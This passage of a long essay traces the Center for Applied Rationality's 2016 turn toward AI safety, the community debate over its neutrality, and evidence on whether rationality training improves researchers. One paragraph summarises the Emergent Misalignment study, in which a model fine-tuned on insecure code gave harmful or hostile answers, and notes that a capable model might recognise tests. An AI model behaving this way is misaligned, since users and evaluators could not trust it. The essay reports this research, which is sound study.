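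The findings had changed little by 2025, when Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues reviewed 54 randomised trials with 10,941 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*. They pooled 41 studies and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations over the controls, enough to move a typical student to about the 60th percentile. They judged every trial to have an unclear or high risk of bias, and they could not say whether the students made better decisions outside the classroom. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025) reported that covering a range of biases helped most. CFAR's workshops cover many techniques and include a good deal of practice, so they might do better than an hour's training or a computer game, but nobody has compared them.

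### From feeling effective to doing good research

Keys acknowledged that the 2015 survey did not focus on how accurately people think or what they achieve in the world. The staff had earlier given some standard tests of rationality to people at a LessWrong meetup, but the scores were so close to the maximum that they left little room to detect improvement. In 2012 they also interviewed people about intellectual topics and graded their reasoning, but they dropped the interviews because the grading was unreliable and took a lot of work. In the LessWrong discussion *No standard metric for CFAR workshops?*, Keys later described the established psychological measures as mainly a "sanity check" that the workshop was doing something. He doubted that a definitive measure of rationality would exist any time soon.

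In *Metrics and Milestones*, part of CFAR's grant proposal to Open Philanthropy, the staff undertook to devise clear metrics within six months and publish them within a year. The list included satisfaction, changes in people's altruistic plans, personal effectiveness and the staff hours needed to run a workshop, none of which directly tests whether someone reasons well. The staff said that without the grant the milestones would not be an immediate priority, because they would have to spend their time selling workshop places.

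An alignment researcher has to choose a question worth answering, notice errors in their own proofs and sometimes give up an idea after months of work. Being more conscientious and motivated will probably help them finish a paper, whether or not the paper is correct. Confidence is an even worse measure of good judgment. The trained students in the field experiment made better choices but felt less sure of them than the other students did, so a survey of confidence would have made the training look harmful. Forecasters eventually find out whether they were right, but someone working on agent foundations may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good.

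A direct test would take people who already do research, admit half of them at random, and have experts judge their later work without knowing who had attended. CFAR later counted how many of its alumni went into AI safety, but that doesn't measure the quality of their research. So few people worked on alignment in those years that such a trial might not have been much bigger than the one in 2012.

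## December 2016: CFAR makes AI safety its focus

On 3 December 2016, Anna Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would now focus on people working on existential risk, especially AI safety. She intended the post, *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* (2016), to be the first of several, and invited anyone in the Bay Area to an open house that evening. A mission statement on CFAR's website and a second long post followed within nine days.

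A year earlier, Salamon had already written that CFAR was partly focusing on the shortage of talent in AI safety. *AI Researcher Anna Salamon* (Kumar, 2016) lists a recommended grant of $111,757 from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, to teach specialised rationality skills to AI researchers. An FLI grant also paid for an experimental workshop in September 2016. CFAR taught most of its standard course to people from machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, then added a day of discussion about alignment.

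Salamon also gave a managerial reason. The staff had spent months trying to arrive at a simple, clear mission "and an organization that actually works". Her model was MIRI under Luke Muehlhauser, who she thought had replaced chaos with a structure people could understand. Open Philanthropy, which made CFAR a grant that year, had published doubts about CFAR's management and operations. An organisation that will work on whatever turns out to be important is hard to manage, because nobody on the staff can reject a project as outside its mission.

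### From AI safety to better thinking

Salamon began by arguing that general artificial intelligence would matter enormously if anyone ever invented it. She broadly accepted the picture in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. She wanted an "existential win", a stable and good future for humanity. When a reader asked why CFAR had picked AI and not nuclear war or totalitarian government, she promised a post on how CFAR had decided.

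Salamon thought that poor thinking, especially in groups, was holding AI safety back more than a shortage of supporters was. This view was less usual, since people who think a problem is neglected generally want more supporters for it. She reasoned that making a safe AI is a research problem and that nobody yet had opinions that would solve it if others simply copied them. A thousand new supporters repeating an argument they could not have worked out for themselves might add money or votes, but would add little to the research.

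Salamon therefore argued that CFAR should improve how people think, alone and in groups, among the small number already concerned with existential risk. She had three groups in mind: students, researchers and project managers in AI who cared about the problem and wanted to think better; effective altruists choosing a career; and "rationality geeks" who wanted to find out how thinking works and how to make it work on something as confusing as AI safety. She suspected that CFAR could improve humanity's chances of survival more per dollar by helping these people than by helping anyone else. She asked readers who felt left out whether they would rather have bad rationality skills themselves or be killed by a scientist or policymaker who had them.

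It is a good question, but it assumes CFAR could improve the scientist's skills. CFAR's trial and survey had found participants somewhat happier and better organised afterwards, but with no clear improvement in their reasoning. Salamon could be right about what was holding AI safety back even if CFAR could do little about it. Her conclusion also depends on researchers mainly lacking thinking skill rather than, say, knowledge of AI or philosophy, and commenters immediately disputed that.

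She explained in a footnote that by "we believe" she meant CFAR would act as though something were true, much as CFAR might promise someone a T-shirt without each employee personally promising one. Individual staff could believe whatever the evidence led them to. An organisation needs some arrangement like this to act before everyone agrees, but it must be hard for an employee to conclude that AI risk is overblown when their colleagues, donors and job description all assume the opposite.

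### Brier-boosting, not signal-boosting

Salamon called the new strategy "Brier-boosting", in contrast to "signal-boosting", which means helping to spread a message. She admitted that the staff were tempted to signal-boost their own favourite ideas about AI.

Suppose that a campaign for some claim about AI moves a listener's belief in it from 30% to 80%. If the claim is true, the listener's Brier score falls from 0.49 to 0.04, a big improvement, since lower is better. If it is false, the score rises from 0.09 to 0.64. The listener gains 0.45 in one case and loses 0.55 in the other. If a fraction *q* of the claims that people campaign for in this way are true, the average change in the score is

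0.55 × (1 − *q*) − 0.45 × *q* = 0.55 − *q*.

The campaigns therefore make listeners more accurate only if more than 55% of the claims are true, regardless of how sure the campaigners feel.

Suppose the listener instead takes a class and gets a bit better at weighing evidence. Their estimates start at 30%, then rise to 60% for true claims and fall to 20% for false ones. Their score improves on both, falling from 0.49 to 0.16 on the true claims and from 0.09 to 0.04 on the false ones. The teacher did not need to know which claims were true. This understandably appealed to someone who thought that nobody, including herself, had the right opinions yet.

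Several mathematically minded readers disliked the name. One pointed out that good forecasters want a low Brier score, so nobody should want to boost it. The same reader complained that the score handles small probabilities badly. If four forecasters give an event chances of 50%, 40%, 1% and one in a million, and it happens, the first two have done about equally well, but one in a million was a far worse answer than 1%. Yet the Brier scores of the first two differ by 0.11, and those of the last two by only about 0.02. With a logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given, the differences are 0.22 and 9.2. This matters for existential risk, where people may well disagree about whether a chance is one in a hundred or one in a million.

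Salamon answered that the name was just a pun. She meant that improving accuracy is better than promoting almost any particular view, and she was not attached to that formula.

Any scoring formula requires knowing what happened. Forecasters can eventually find that out for questions about next year's AI systems, but the question behind CFAR's new mission was whether advanced AI will end in catastrophe. That will be settled at most once, and there may be nobody left afterward to score the forecasts. CFAR would have to hope that people who got better at forecasting ordinary things also got better at thinking about this question.

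Alyssa Vance, the first commenter, thought that CFAR should pay more attention to having ideas. A friend of Vance's had proposed starting a new country in Antarctica by shipping in nuclear power plants and melting the ice with heaters. Vance considered this stupid, but about six months later the same friend thought up and carried out a profitable business plan. Vance guessed that people around CFAR had not practised coming up with such ideas. The comment shows a limit of Brier-boosting, even as a metaphor, because someone can score very well on other people's questions without ever thinking of a new one, and a young research field badly needs new questions.

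### What CFAR would keep of neutrality

Readers were not sure how much had changed. At least one misread the title of the first post as "CFAR's new focus: AI safety" and only later noticed the comma and the "and". Salamon had added a postscript calling AI safety CFAR's explicit aim, but she deleted it after a commenter argued that the framing mattered a great deal. The commenter would have been much happier with a CFAR that promoted rationality in general and had a project on AI safety, even if its short-term activities were nearly the same. The commenter also found the mission statement full of jargon and was bemused that the page didn't display a clear statement of the mission prominently.

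On 12 December, in *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, Salamon sorted what people had wanted from cause neutrality into what CFAR could still offer and what it could not. The staff would try to give students all the information the students would want, even if the staff thought some of it misleading or likely to lead to the wrong conclusion. They would introduce students to skilled thinkers the students would want to meet, whatever those thinkers believed. They would let each student's values and arguments develop, whichever side this helped. She summed this up as cooperating with a student's "extrapolated volition", roughly what the student would want after more thought. This included her rule against doing anything that would work less well if people understood it.

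The promise about information puzzled one reader, and another explained it with an example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, a social democrat, what she knows about a policy question. Alice will be tempted to give him the evidence for her own view. She could instead tell him everything relevant she knows, or everything a person with his assumptions would find credible. Salamon was promising that CFAR would resist Alice's temptation. Someone replying for CFAR confirmed this, or at least that the staff would seriously try.

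Salamon refused to have CFAR hide its staff's views to attract people who would otherwise be wary, which her rule forbade. She also said that CFAR was too small to promote all uses of rationality evenly or try to reach all kinds of people equally. It would start from AI safety and look for people who could learn better thinking skills from CFAR and do more for AI safety with them. They did not have to be mathematicians. A reader who asked about people in policy or management who would never do research at MIRI was told that CFAR would love to help them train.

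CFAR would keep running its ordinary workshops "at least for now", and would probably put about as much work into developing them as before. It thought that an independent community of people doing varied things would improve the art of rationality, and it still needed the workshop fees.

Salamon's promises covered how staff would treat people who had already come to a workshop. The mission would still influence whom CFAR invited and which classes it developed. Those choices can affect what participants believe by the end of a workshop, even if everyone there is scrupulously honest.

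### Methods that favour one answer

The fullest case against the change came from the lawyer who had hoped that rationality training would produce tycoons and mayors. If CFAR's official view was that AI risk mattered most, the lawyer argued, its staff would work almost entirely with people who agreed and spend their evenings with them too. They would be enormously tempted to discover and teach only methods of reasoning that supported this view. Students would get the best thinking tools that also encouraged people to work on AI, rather than the best available. Even perfect honesty would not entirely solve this, because people who worry about AI may tend to think alike, and CFAR would be cutting itself off from what people who think differently could teach it.

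The blogger Ozy Brennan made a similar point with an imaginary CFAR devoted to deworming. Many effective altruists have supported treating children in poor countries for parasitic worms, though researchers dispute how much good it does. Brennan asked readers to suppose that reading scientific studies is an important rationality skill, and that people who learn it become less enthusiastic about deworming. Without lying or noticing that anything had gone wrong, the staff of Deworming CFAR might avoid teaching the skill, or they might run a pilot class, see enthusiasm fall, and conclude that learning to read studies makes people less rational.

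LessWrong readers discussed this under the heading *Ozy’s thoughts on CFAR’s mission statement*. One agreed that CFAR was more likely than most to mistake a sensible loss of interest in AI for a failure of training, but thought avoiding that mistake was an elementary test for such an organisation. Another found it hard to imagine that deworming was the most important cause in the world, or urgent in the way AI was. A commenter also recalled that Eliezer Yudkowsky had started LessWrong largely because people's existing standards of reasoning were not good enough for a problem as difficult as AI, with so little evidence at each step.

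The reply about urgency seems to me to support Brennan's argument, since people are more likely to bend their reasoning for a cause they think is urgent. The historical reply shows that concern about AI was there from the start, but then the possible bias would have been there from the start too.

CFAR's own answer was the slogan "rationality for its own sake, for the sake of existential risk". The idea was that people who bend their reasoning to serve a cause end up serving it badly, so even someone who cared only about AI risk should want CFAR's staff to care about the truth for its own sake. This is hard to fault as an aim, but it doesn't help the staff notice when they are failing to meet it.

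The lawyer thought failure would be especially hard to notice in work on AI risk. People working on global warming, like the public, can check the world's average temperature. Someone who has spent ten years on nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead knows they are not doing well. But only technical experts could begin to judge progress on AI risk. The lawyer asked how many of the best experts would still be able to accuse CFAR of failure if it had trained them and they had come to regard it as a source of wisdom.

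A defender of the change replied that AI risk was important enough that the staff wanted to work on it despite great uncertainty and no obvious feedback. That is a fair reason to work on AI risk, but a much weaker reason to make it the main place for trying out new thinking techniques, which need feedback more than most things do. Salamon did think that the results of the summer programme with MIRI were easier to see than those of ordinary workshops, although it is easier to see that someone has joined a field than that their thinking has improved it.

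### Who would stay away

A guest who had really enjoyed CFAR's workshop that May told Salamon they had been willing to come partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, "or at least pretends to be". The guest was very sceptical of much of MIRI's work but open to being convinced. They were also uncomfortable about being linked socially with AI safety. The reaction they most feared when they mentioned rationalists was "oh, the basilisk people?" Roko's basilisk is a notorious LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help create it.

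Other supporters worried about recruitment. One described how CFAR drew people to the Bay Area as "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk), and asked whether attracting them would now be harder. Somebody replied that CFAR might attract fewer people but ones more relevant to AI safety, which could be an improvement. This makes sense if CFAR already knew what sort of person AI safety needed. But if the field was as confused as Salamon believed, people who seemed irrelevant or sceptical might have had something to teach it.

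The slogan also shows how at least one friendly observer had understood CFAR's neutral years. A less friendly observer asked whether AI had been CFAR's "endgame all along", now that it had built up a base of people who liked it. Others were relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals. I think both reactions were reasonable, because future participants now knew what the staff hoped for, while past participants had learned something some of them would have liked to know before booking.

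Nobody offered much evidence about the effect on reputation. The reader who had objected to the framing listed the possible damage from tying rationality closely to AI safety as a mild negative, and said there might also be benefits. Another person thought the experiment worth trying, because if AI damaged CFAR's brand, the same people could start a new programme under another name. But unless they told people who was running it, the new programme would have brought back the problem Salamon was trying to end.

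At least two donors withdrew. The lawyer expected to stop making modest annual donations. The donor who had limited their giving for years because they doubted CFAR's neutrality now refused to give "even 1 cent", and offered to support a truly neutral organisation more generously than they had ever supported CFAR. A third donor liked the change and intended to keep giving. Someone planning a gift to MIRI asked whether CFAR might now be the better choice. Salamon replied that both were very good buys that year, though the case for MIRI was probably more straightforward.

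### One organisation or two

Most of the critics did not want CFAR to stop working with AI researchers. The lawyer thought a series of seminars for them was a good idea, but asked what CFAR would gain by specialising completely, for example by running four seminars a quarter for AI researchers instead of two for them and two for the general public. The lawyer expected the loss of ideas from everyone else to outweigh the gain, so that full specialisation would increase the risk from AI.

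The reader who had objected to the framing proposed two organisations. A new group could work on thinking about AI while CFAR continued to teach rationality, just as GiveWell had kept recommending charities after Open Philanthropy split off from it. Salamon guessed that there was not enough money or staff to run a good separate rationality organisation. She added that CFAR still wanted an independent rationality community and so should support one itself. She had some reason to worry about money, since the previous winter's fundraiser had left CFAR with very small reserves. The reader disagreed, replying that money and staff would probably be sufficient within a few years, that a split might be easier early than late, and that the neutral organisation should keep the CFAR name because the name was worth more to it.

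Someone replying to the lawyer made the best argument for a full commitment, which was that it would help people coordinate. Suppose an engineer is thinking of leaving a job to build software for an alignment researcher. The engineer needs to know that the researcher will still be working on alignment when the software is ready. The researcher, who has to plan experiments around the software, needs to know that the engineer is counting on this and won't switch to something else. If everyone in a group is dedicated to AI safety and knows that everyone else is too, they can make plans that depend on each other's. They could not assume this dedication in a group that CFAR had gathered while presenting itself as more or less neutral. CFAR's open commitment might also lead other people to take AI safety more seriously. The commenter admitted that these benefits would be hard to quantify but distrusted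 anyone who was confident that they were small.

This is a good reason for some group to have an open commitment, but MIRI already had one. A shared commitment also has a drawback that matters particularly for CFAR, which was proposing to teach people to change their minds when the evidence changed. Once other people's plans depend on your staying worried about AI, it becomes harder to tell them that you have changed your mind.

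One commenter took coordination much further than anything Salamon had proposed and called for a leader for whom many people in the community would be willing to sacrifice. The suggested candidates were Yudkowsky, the investor Peter Thiel and the blogger Scott Alexander. Several others objected. One argued that a single leader's mistakes would do more damage, and another that people have fewer new ideas in a hierarchy. A third said that anyone who thought they would be more useful if they sacrificed themselves for a leader should first fix that problem in themselves.

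Defenders of the change could also point to what CFAR had already done for AI safety. Two founders of FLI, the physicist Max Tegmark and the programmer and investor Jaan Tallinn, had attended CFAR workshops. FLI then held a conference in Puerto Rico, helped by many volunteers whom CFAR had inspired, and Elon Musk pledged $10 million to AI safety. This is one commenter's account, and the conference might well have happened anyway. If the account is right, CFAR could be valuable to AI safety. But CFAR taught Tegmark and Tallinn while it was still publicly neutral, so the example does not show that it needed to give up its neutrality.

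### Galef's departure from the presidency

Julia Galef was CFAR's president until 2016, when Salamon replaced her, according to the EA Forum's page on CFAR. As late as September, Kumar gave Salamon's title as executive director. Salamon had the most definite views about AI of the founders, while Galef had joined to build a cause-neutral organisation. CFAR also changed its mission that year, but it is unclear whether either change caused the other.

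Salamon admitted that she had let several people down, most notably Galef and Michael Smith. She expected that the simpler mission would make it easier for her and CFAR to avoid letting people down in future. That is plausible for new colleagues and guests, who could read the mission before they joined, but the change could not give Galef and Smith the organisation they had signed up for.

Galef was about to start Convergence, a small project to arrange double crux conversations between effective altruists and people in technology, universities and similar places who were close to the movement. Salamon said it would operate under CFAR for the time being and take no position on AI. She mentioned it to the reader who wanted two organisations, in case it met some of that need. The reader was happy to hear about it but thought it too specialised to make much difference.

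## The argument that rationality training makes better alignment researchers

Salamon never set out the reasoning behind the new mission as a list of premises, but it needs roughly these five:

1. People who work on alignment get little feedback from reality when they go wrong.
2. Their work therefore depends, more than most technical work does, on careful reasoning about confusing questions.
3. Careful reasoning of this kind differs from intelligence and technical knowledge, so a field cannot get it just by hiring brilliant AI researchers.
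4. People can learn it in days or weeks.
5. CFAR can teach it.

Someone could easily believe the first three premises and still think the workshops were a waste of money. A reader who thinks each of the five premises is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33% (0.8^5). That might still justify the workshops, which were cheap compared with what their supporters thought was at stake.

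### Feedback from reality

A programmer who makes a mistake often sees a test fail within minutes. MIRI's researchers were mostly working on definitions. They could prove a correct theorem about a definition that didn't capture the intended concept, and no automated test would catch the mistake.

This described the field better in 2016 than it does now. Much alignment work today consists of experiments on real models, which can show within days that a researcher is wrong. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), for example, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's model GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for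 insecure code for a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. Hardly anyone would have predicted both results without running the experiments.

But such experiments show only what a model did in a test. Experiments on GPT-4o cannot establish how a far more capable model would behave, especially one that recognised the test. Researchers also have to decide what to measure and what would count as an explanation, and a confused idea can survive many experiments. Feedback is no longer scarce across the whole field, but it is still scarce on the behaviour of far more capable models, the question that brought many people into the field.

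Researchers could find out how scarce feedback is by writing down, before each new generation of models, which safety results they expect to carry over. If their forecasts are accurate, experiments on today's models are good feedback about tomorrow's. Otherwise, the old description still fits more of the field than it seems to.

### Confusing questions

At the workshops that CFAR later ran for computer scientists, one instructor often met a confusion that was rare at other workshops. Capable engineers asked why having a goal was a good reason to pursue it, or whether a statement like "x is good" meant anything. The instructor would point to a nearby tree. "Tree" can mean a member of a family of related organisms, the object over there, or a particular arrangement of particles. Whether the tree is "strong" depends on whether you are asking about its chance of falling over or its molecular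 bonds. In the same way, whether a goal is "good" depends on whether you mean by society's standards, by your present preferences, or by the preferences you might have after more thought. This explanation often cleared up the confusion. Alignment researchers are trying to give machines the right goals, so a researcher who is confused about what "right" means could do a lot of excellent engineering that doesn't help.

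In the comments on *Further discussion of CFAR’s focus on AI safety*, a critic had already proposed another remedy for this sort of problem, which was to have AI experts work with philosophers, much as doctors do in medical ethics. The critic agreed that AI safety touches on ethics and the philosophy of mind, and that people with technical backgrounds might be weak in both. But the critic thought collaboration was the obvious answer, arguing that knowledge of a subject matters far more than raw intelligence or general thinking skills. The critic also expected someone with hands-on experience of AI to make fewer naive assumptions about it than someone who only theorised about its dangers.

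The story of the tree partly supports the critic. The instructor had borrowed the idea from philosophy, despite having a low opinion of it as an academic field, and a philosopher in the room might have done just as well. But engineers won't consult a philosopher unless they notice that their discussion has run into a philosophical confusion.

A few years later, someone answering on CFAR's behalf gave a different reason for doubt. They wrote that spelling out your reasoning so that others can check it helps more in mature fields than in the earliest stages of a field like AI safety, where progress often comes from thoughts in the shower and from hunches that nobody can yet put into words. If that is right, "careful reasoning" includes both following a hunch and checking it, and a course could improve one skill while neglecting the other.

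One could get evidence on all this by looking at ideas about alignment that researchers once held and later gave up, and checking who found the errors and how. The critic was right if the people who found them usually knew more mathematics, machine learning or philosophy than everyone else, and CFAR was right if they knew no more but had thought more carefully.

### Clever people who do not examine their own thinking

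The same critic had first asked whether the people most likely to affect AI safety, those who know a lot about AI, were likely to be badly lacking in rationality.

Another commenter agreed, saying that knowing a lot about AI mostly indicates raw intelligence and a particular kind of curiosity, neither of which has much to do with "street rationality". Plenty of very intelligent people do almost no metacognition (thinking about their own thinking). A reader who knew a lot of mathematics offered a personal example. When teachers pushed topics, the reader got curious about some and thought about them a great deal, but never considered where to aim that curiosity or whether there was a faster way to learn.

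A defender of CFAR also described how a lack of metacognition might do harm. AI researchers who admitted that safety was a real problem would have to admit that their own work might be dangerous, so it would be more comfortable to dismiss the worry as Luddite scaremongering. The defender had never heard a mathematics professor or graduate student wonder aloud whether pure mathematics was mostly useless and overfunded.

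The critic applied the same argument to safety researchers. A safety researcher might cling to a false belief that AI safety is a huge problem, because without it they would be "a nobody working on a non-problem". If both kinds of researcher deceive themselves, both could still benefit from metacognition. But CFAR would then have had as much reason to help MIRI's staff question their fears as to help sceptical AI researchers take those fears seriously.

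The critic also thought that people who had learned a lot about AI must already be using their intelligence fairly well. Pointing to academics with irrational beliefs wasn't enough, because people can keep such beliefs away from their work. CFAR's defenders needed to show that AI experts made errors when working on safety. This was a fair demand, but the defenders mostly answered it with examples from outside AI safety.

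The best of these examples was about a textbook. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman recalls a team he put together in Israel in the 1970s to design a high school course on judgment and decision making. It included experienced teachers, some of his students and Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development. They met every Friday afternoon for about a year, outlined the syllabus and wrote a couple of chapters. One day, while they were discussing how to estimate uncertain quantities, Kahneman used the method they planned to teach and asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft of the textbook. The estimates ran from one and a half to two and a half years.

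Kahneman then asked Fox about similar teams. Fox could think of quite a few, and realised as he answered that about 40% had never finished. The rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman asked how this team compared, and Fox said it was slightly below average, though his own estimate had been as hopeful as everyone else's. After a few minutes of aimless debate, the team carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took another eight years. By then Kahneman had left the team and the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

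The reader who brought this up on LessWrong concluded that experts cannot be trusted to apply their expertise to their own lives. If the discoverer of the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things will take, could fall for it himself, then a brilliant AI researcher might also have poor judgment about AI. Someone else immediately drew the opposite conclusion, that teachers of rationality must be failing to improve anybody's rationality if even he could fall for it. A third person thought this much too strong, since knowing about a fallacy might make people less prone to it without making them immune.

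Both sides were relying on a slightly wrong version of the story. By Kahneman's account, he stumbled during this episode on the difference between forecasting from the details of your own project and forecasting from the record of similar projects. He and Amos Tversky later named these the inside view and the outside view. The two-year estimates are therefore weak evidence about whether people who have studied this error still make it.

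The team now had the right information and ignored it. Kahneman thinks they should have quit that day, and that none of them would have been willing to work six more years on a project with a 40% chance of failure.

CFAR's supporters can say that a single good question produced a far better forecast, and that people can learn to ask such questions. The critic who put knowledge first can say that the question would have been useless without Fox, who knew about the other teams. Anyone who doubts workshops altogether can point out that the team had the question, the expert and a professional interest in good judgment, and still wasted years. A course that only taught better forecasting would not have saved them. Like alignment researchers, they also needed to be able to drop a project they had grown attached to, in front of colleagues who were attached to it too.

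One could test whether careful reasoning is a separate skill by scoring researchers on how well they revise their views, then checking whether the scores predict the quality of their later work among people of similar intelligence and technical experience. If the scores don't predict it, the distinction is of little practical use in choosing or training researchers.

### Days or weeks

CFAR's best evidence that people could learn quickly was the three-week MIRI Summer Fellows Program of 2015. In its appeal to donors that winter, CFAR quoted Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, who called the programme "a resounding success". He said that many participants had gained new skills relevant to alignment research and that MIRI had hired several people as a direct result. Soares had good reason to judge the people he hired carefully, because he would have to work with them. But MIRI had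 paid CFAR $85,000 to develop and run the programme, and he was giving a testimonial for a fundraiser. The new skills he mentioned might also have been in mathematics rather than rationality.

An ordinary workshop was much shorter, and the staff had been unhappy with how they taught it. They had taught one technique after another, which they compared to sounding out a word letter by letter without reading it. By the end of 2015 they were fitting the techniques into the first two days and spending the rest on combining them. They thought this gave participants a better sense of the whole skill.

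CFAR expected guests to keep learning after the workshop. Salamon told a reader who doubted the format that guests afterwards got emails, group calls, individual sessions and a partner to hold them to their plans. Alumni could also come to a weekly practice session. So the realistic claim was that a workshop could start a much longer process of learning. That makes the training harder to scale up, because it needs people who will keep practising and others nearby to practise with.

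This argument is in tension with the claim about feedback. If alignment researchers seldom find out when they are wrong, students cannot learn careful reasoning by practising on alignment. Alyssa Vance had suggested that students start with practice problems whose answers somebody already knows, as in mathematics, and work up to real ones. Salamon gave some examples CFAR used, such as estimating how many minutes you will spend commuting over the next year and how many barrels of oil the world bought in 1970. Anyone can quickly check the answer to the oil question, but answering it is very different from finding the right definition of an agent. The gains from training forecasters were also on the kind of question they had trained for.

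Another reader proposed comparing people's results on prediction markets, where they bet on future events, before and after a workshop. That would be easy, but it would cover only questions that are settled fairly soon. A test closer to the job would be to give fellows a flawed argument about alignment to review on the first day, another on the last day and a third six months later, and count how many of the flaws they found. Half the fellows would get the arguments in a different order, in case one was easier than the others.

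### CFAR as the teacher

CFAR's staff thought that working with future researchers had made them better teachers. The summer fellows were themselves trying to understand how minds work, and they insisted on a working model of whatever the instructors were trying to teach. Teaching people like that helps instructors find the parts of a lesson that lack substance.

Vance asked what CFAR's students had discovered, arguing that if someone teaches bridge-building, one expects her students to have built some models and, eventually, a few real bridges. Salamon replied in January 2016, four years after CFAR began, that some were running start-ups or doing research, at MIRI and elsewhere, but that she knew of no notable discoveries "yet". Another reader had learned useful things from CFAR and the Sequences, but almost all of them helped with getting things done, and hardly any with working out what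 was true. The surveys of participants had found much the same.

Notable discoveries are rare in any field, so their absence after four years doesn't prove much. A more serious problem was that CFAR lacked a good way to tell whether it was succeeding. In 2015 the staff devised and began tracking a measure of how strategically useful participants were before and after training, but they soon found it too unwieldy and socially awkward to use regularly. The metrics that CFAR promised Open Philanthropy did not cover research quality either. Salamon later said that CFAR had gone astray partly because it was hard to tell good techniques from bad ones.

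A sceptic's objection in the December 2016 discussion suggests a better test. The sceptic wrote that if CFAR could reliably make people less prone to the planning fallacy, it was wasting its time on AI safety, because it could make a fortune teaching the software industry. People who fear human extinction may have better things to do than make money, although the money could also fund a lot of safety research. But software teams would be good subjects for an experiment, because they constantly estimate how long tasks will take and learn within weeks how wrong they were. CFAR could have trained half the teams at a company, chosen at random, and compared all the teams' estimates with their delivery dates. At least one company would probably have considered it, since CFAR had run a small training for a business in 2015 and charged only enough to cover its costs.

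Good results would have shown that CFAR could teach one part of careful reasoning, and that the training worked outside the classroom. To show that CFAR in particular was needed, somebody would also have had to compare it with another teacher, such as an experienced researcher spending the same number of days with the same students.

When CFAR set up Labs at the end of 2015, it asked the group to find out which skills have the highest impact, how to detect them, how to train them, and whether CFAR's training was affecting what mattered in its most able students. These were the right questions, and the mission CFAR adopted a year later depended on encouraging answers to all four.

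### Skill, motivation, contacts and selection

Even if CFAR could not teach anyone to reason better, its workshops might have helped alignment research in other ways. Suppose MIRI hires four people after a summer programme.

Ana arrived as a good mathematician who tended to get attached to her first definition. She learned to attack her own definitions and now drops bad ones in a week instead of a year. Ben reasoned as well before the programme as after it, but he had been going to work for a hedge fund. Three weeks of talking about AI risk persuaded him to work on it instead. Chloe was already skilled and persuaded, but nobody else in her town cared about the subject. At the programme she met the person who later hired her. Dev arrived with the skill, the motivation and the contacts. MIRI would have hired him anyway and used the programme to assess him.

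Only Ana fits the five premises. Ben gained motivation and Chloe gained contacts. The programme merely selected Dev, who was already suitable, though this still saved MIRI some trouble and perhaps a bad hire. Soares would have been equally pleased with all four, and a count of alumni working in AI safety, of the kind CFAR later published, would include them all.

These effects can be roughly separated. If selection explains most of the success, applicants CFAR narrowly rejected should do nearly as well as those it narrowly admitted. If contacts explain it, a three-week holiday with the same people and no classes should work about as well as the programme. An effect on motivation should change participants' career plans without improving their work. An effect on skill should improve the work of people like Ana, who were going to do alignment research anyway.

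What CFAR should have told people also depends on which of these mattered most. It could advertise skills training to anyone, whatever they believed about AI. But if the real benefit was that people like Ben changed their plans, CFAR was mainly recruiting, even if it did so honestly. A former staff member later raised the possibility that most of what CFAR could usefully do was find the right people, and that there may have been few of them.

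The defenders' own examples of people who could affect AI safety also give reason to doubt that CFAR's influence came from teaching skills. They named Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and people who worked or might work at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The critic asked how CFAR would sell rationality training to them, since it could hardly tell such people that they didn't know how to win. One answer was to offer them a workshop on thinking rationally about the risks of advanced AI. Another was that the sales pitch had already worked on the FLI founders Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn. But both were accomplished before they came to CFAR. If CFAR made a difference to them, it more likely did so by interesting them in a problem and introducing them to others who cared about it than by improving their reasoning.

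### How programmes train researchers now

Programmes that train alignment researchers today divide their time very differently from CFAR's experimental workshop of 2016, which gave one day to alignment and the rest to CFAR's standard course. ARENA, a London course for people who want to do technical work on AI safety, lasted five weeks in 2025. Participants spent four weeks on neural networks, the inner workings of language models, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and methods of testing models, and the fifth on a project of their own. The timetable had no separate week for general reasoning. MATS, a larger programme based mainly in Berkeley, gave its participants ten weeks of research under an established researcher in the summer of 2025. It also assigned them research managers, who helped them plan and get unstuck. This help is probably the closest thing in either programme to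 a CFAR class.

The organisers may still think careful reasoning is important. A mentor who points out a simpler explanation for a student's experimental result is teaching careful reasoning on a problem the student cares about, and can see the next week whether the student has learned it. The critic of 2016, who thought general skills were no substitute for knowing the subject, would presumably approve. But ARENA and MATS also choose their participants, introduce them to employers and surround them with people who think the work matters, so if their graduates do well, it will be just as hard to tell how much the teaching contributed.

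## 2017 to 2020: workshops as a hiring route into MIRI

A few months after CFAR made AI safety its focus, MIRI began to want more programmers. In 2017 it took on research projects that, according to its review of that year, relied much more on hands-on programming. MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) describes the projects' aims, which included finding "entirely new low-level foundations for optimization" and working out parts of cognition that could be "very transparent". Roughly, MIRI hoped to build systems whose thinking people could follow. It kept most of the details private. In 2018 it made growth one of its two main goals, and by December 2019, according to MIRI (2019), donors had helped it double its research team in two years.

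CFAR was already running the summer fellows programme for MIRI, but this was a slow way to hire engineers. The programme ran only once a year, and CFAR closed applications for the August 2019 retreat at the end of March. From February 2018, some of CFAR's staff also ran AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), a four-day workshop for about 15 guests, about nine times a year, or around 135 places a year. AIRCS began as a fairly independent project that sometimes used CFAR's logistical help, and grew into one of the main things CFAR did.

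MIRI covered the direct costs and lent researchers to help run the workshops. Guests paid nothing, and MIRI offered to fly them in from anywhere in the world. They stayed at CFAR's house in Bodega Bay, a former bed-and-breakfast two hours' drive from Berkeley. About half the curriculum was rationality training, and the other half covered alignment, including approaches that competed with MIRI's.

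### From a Facebook post to a decision

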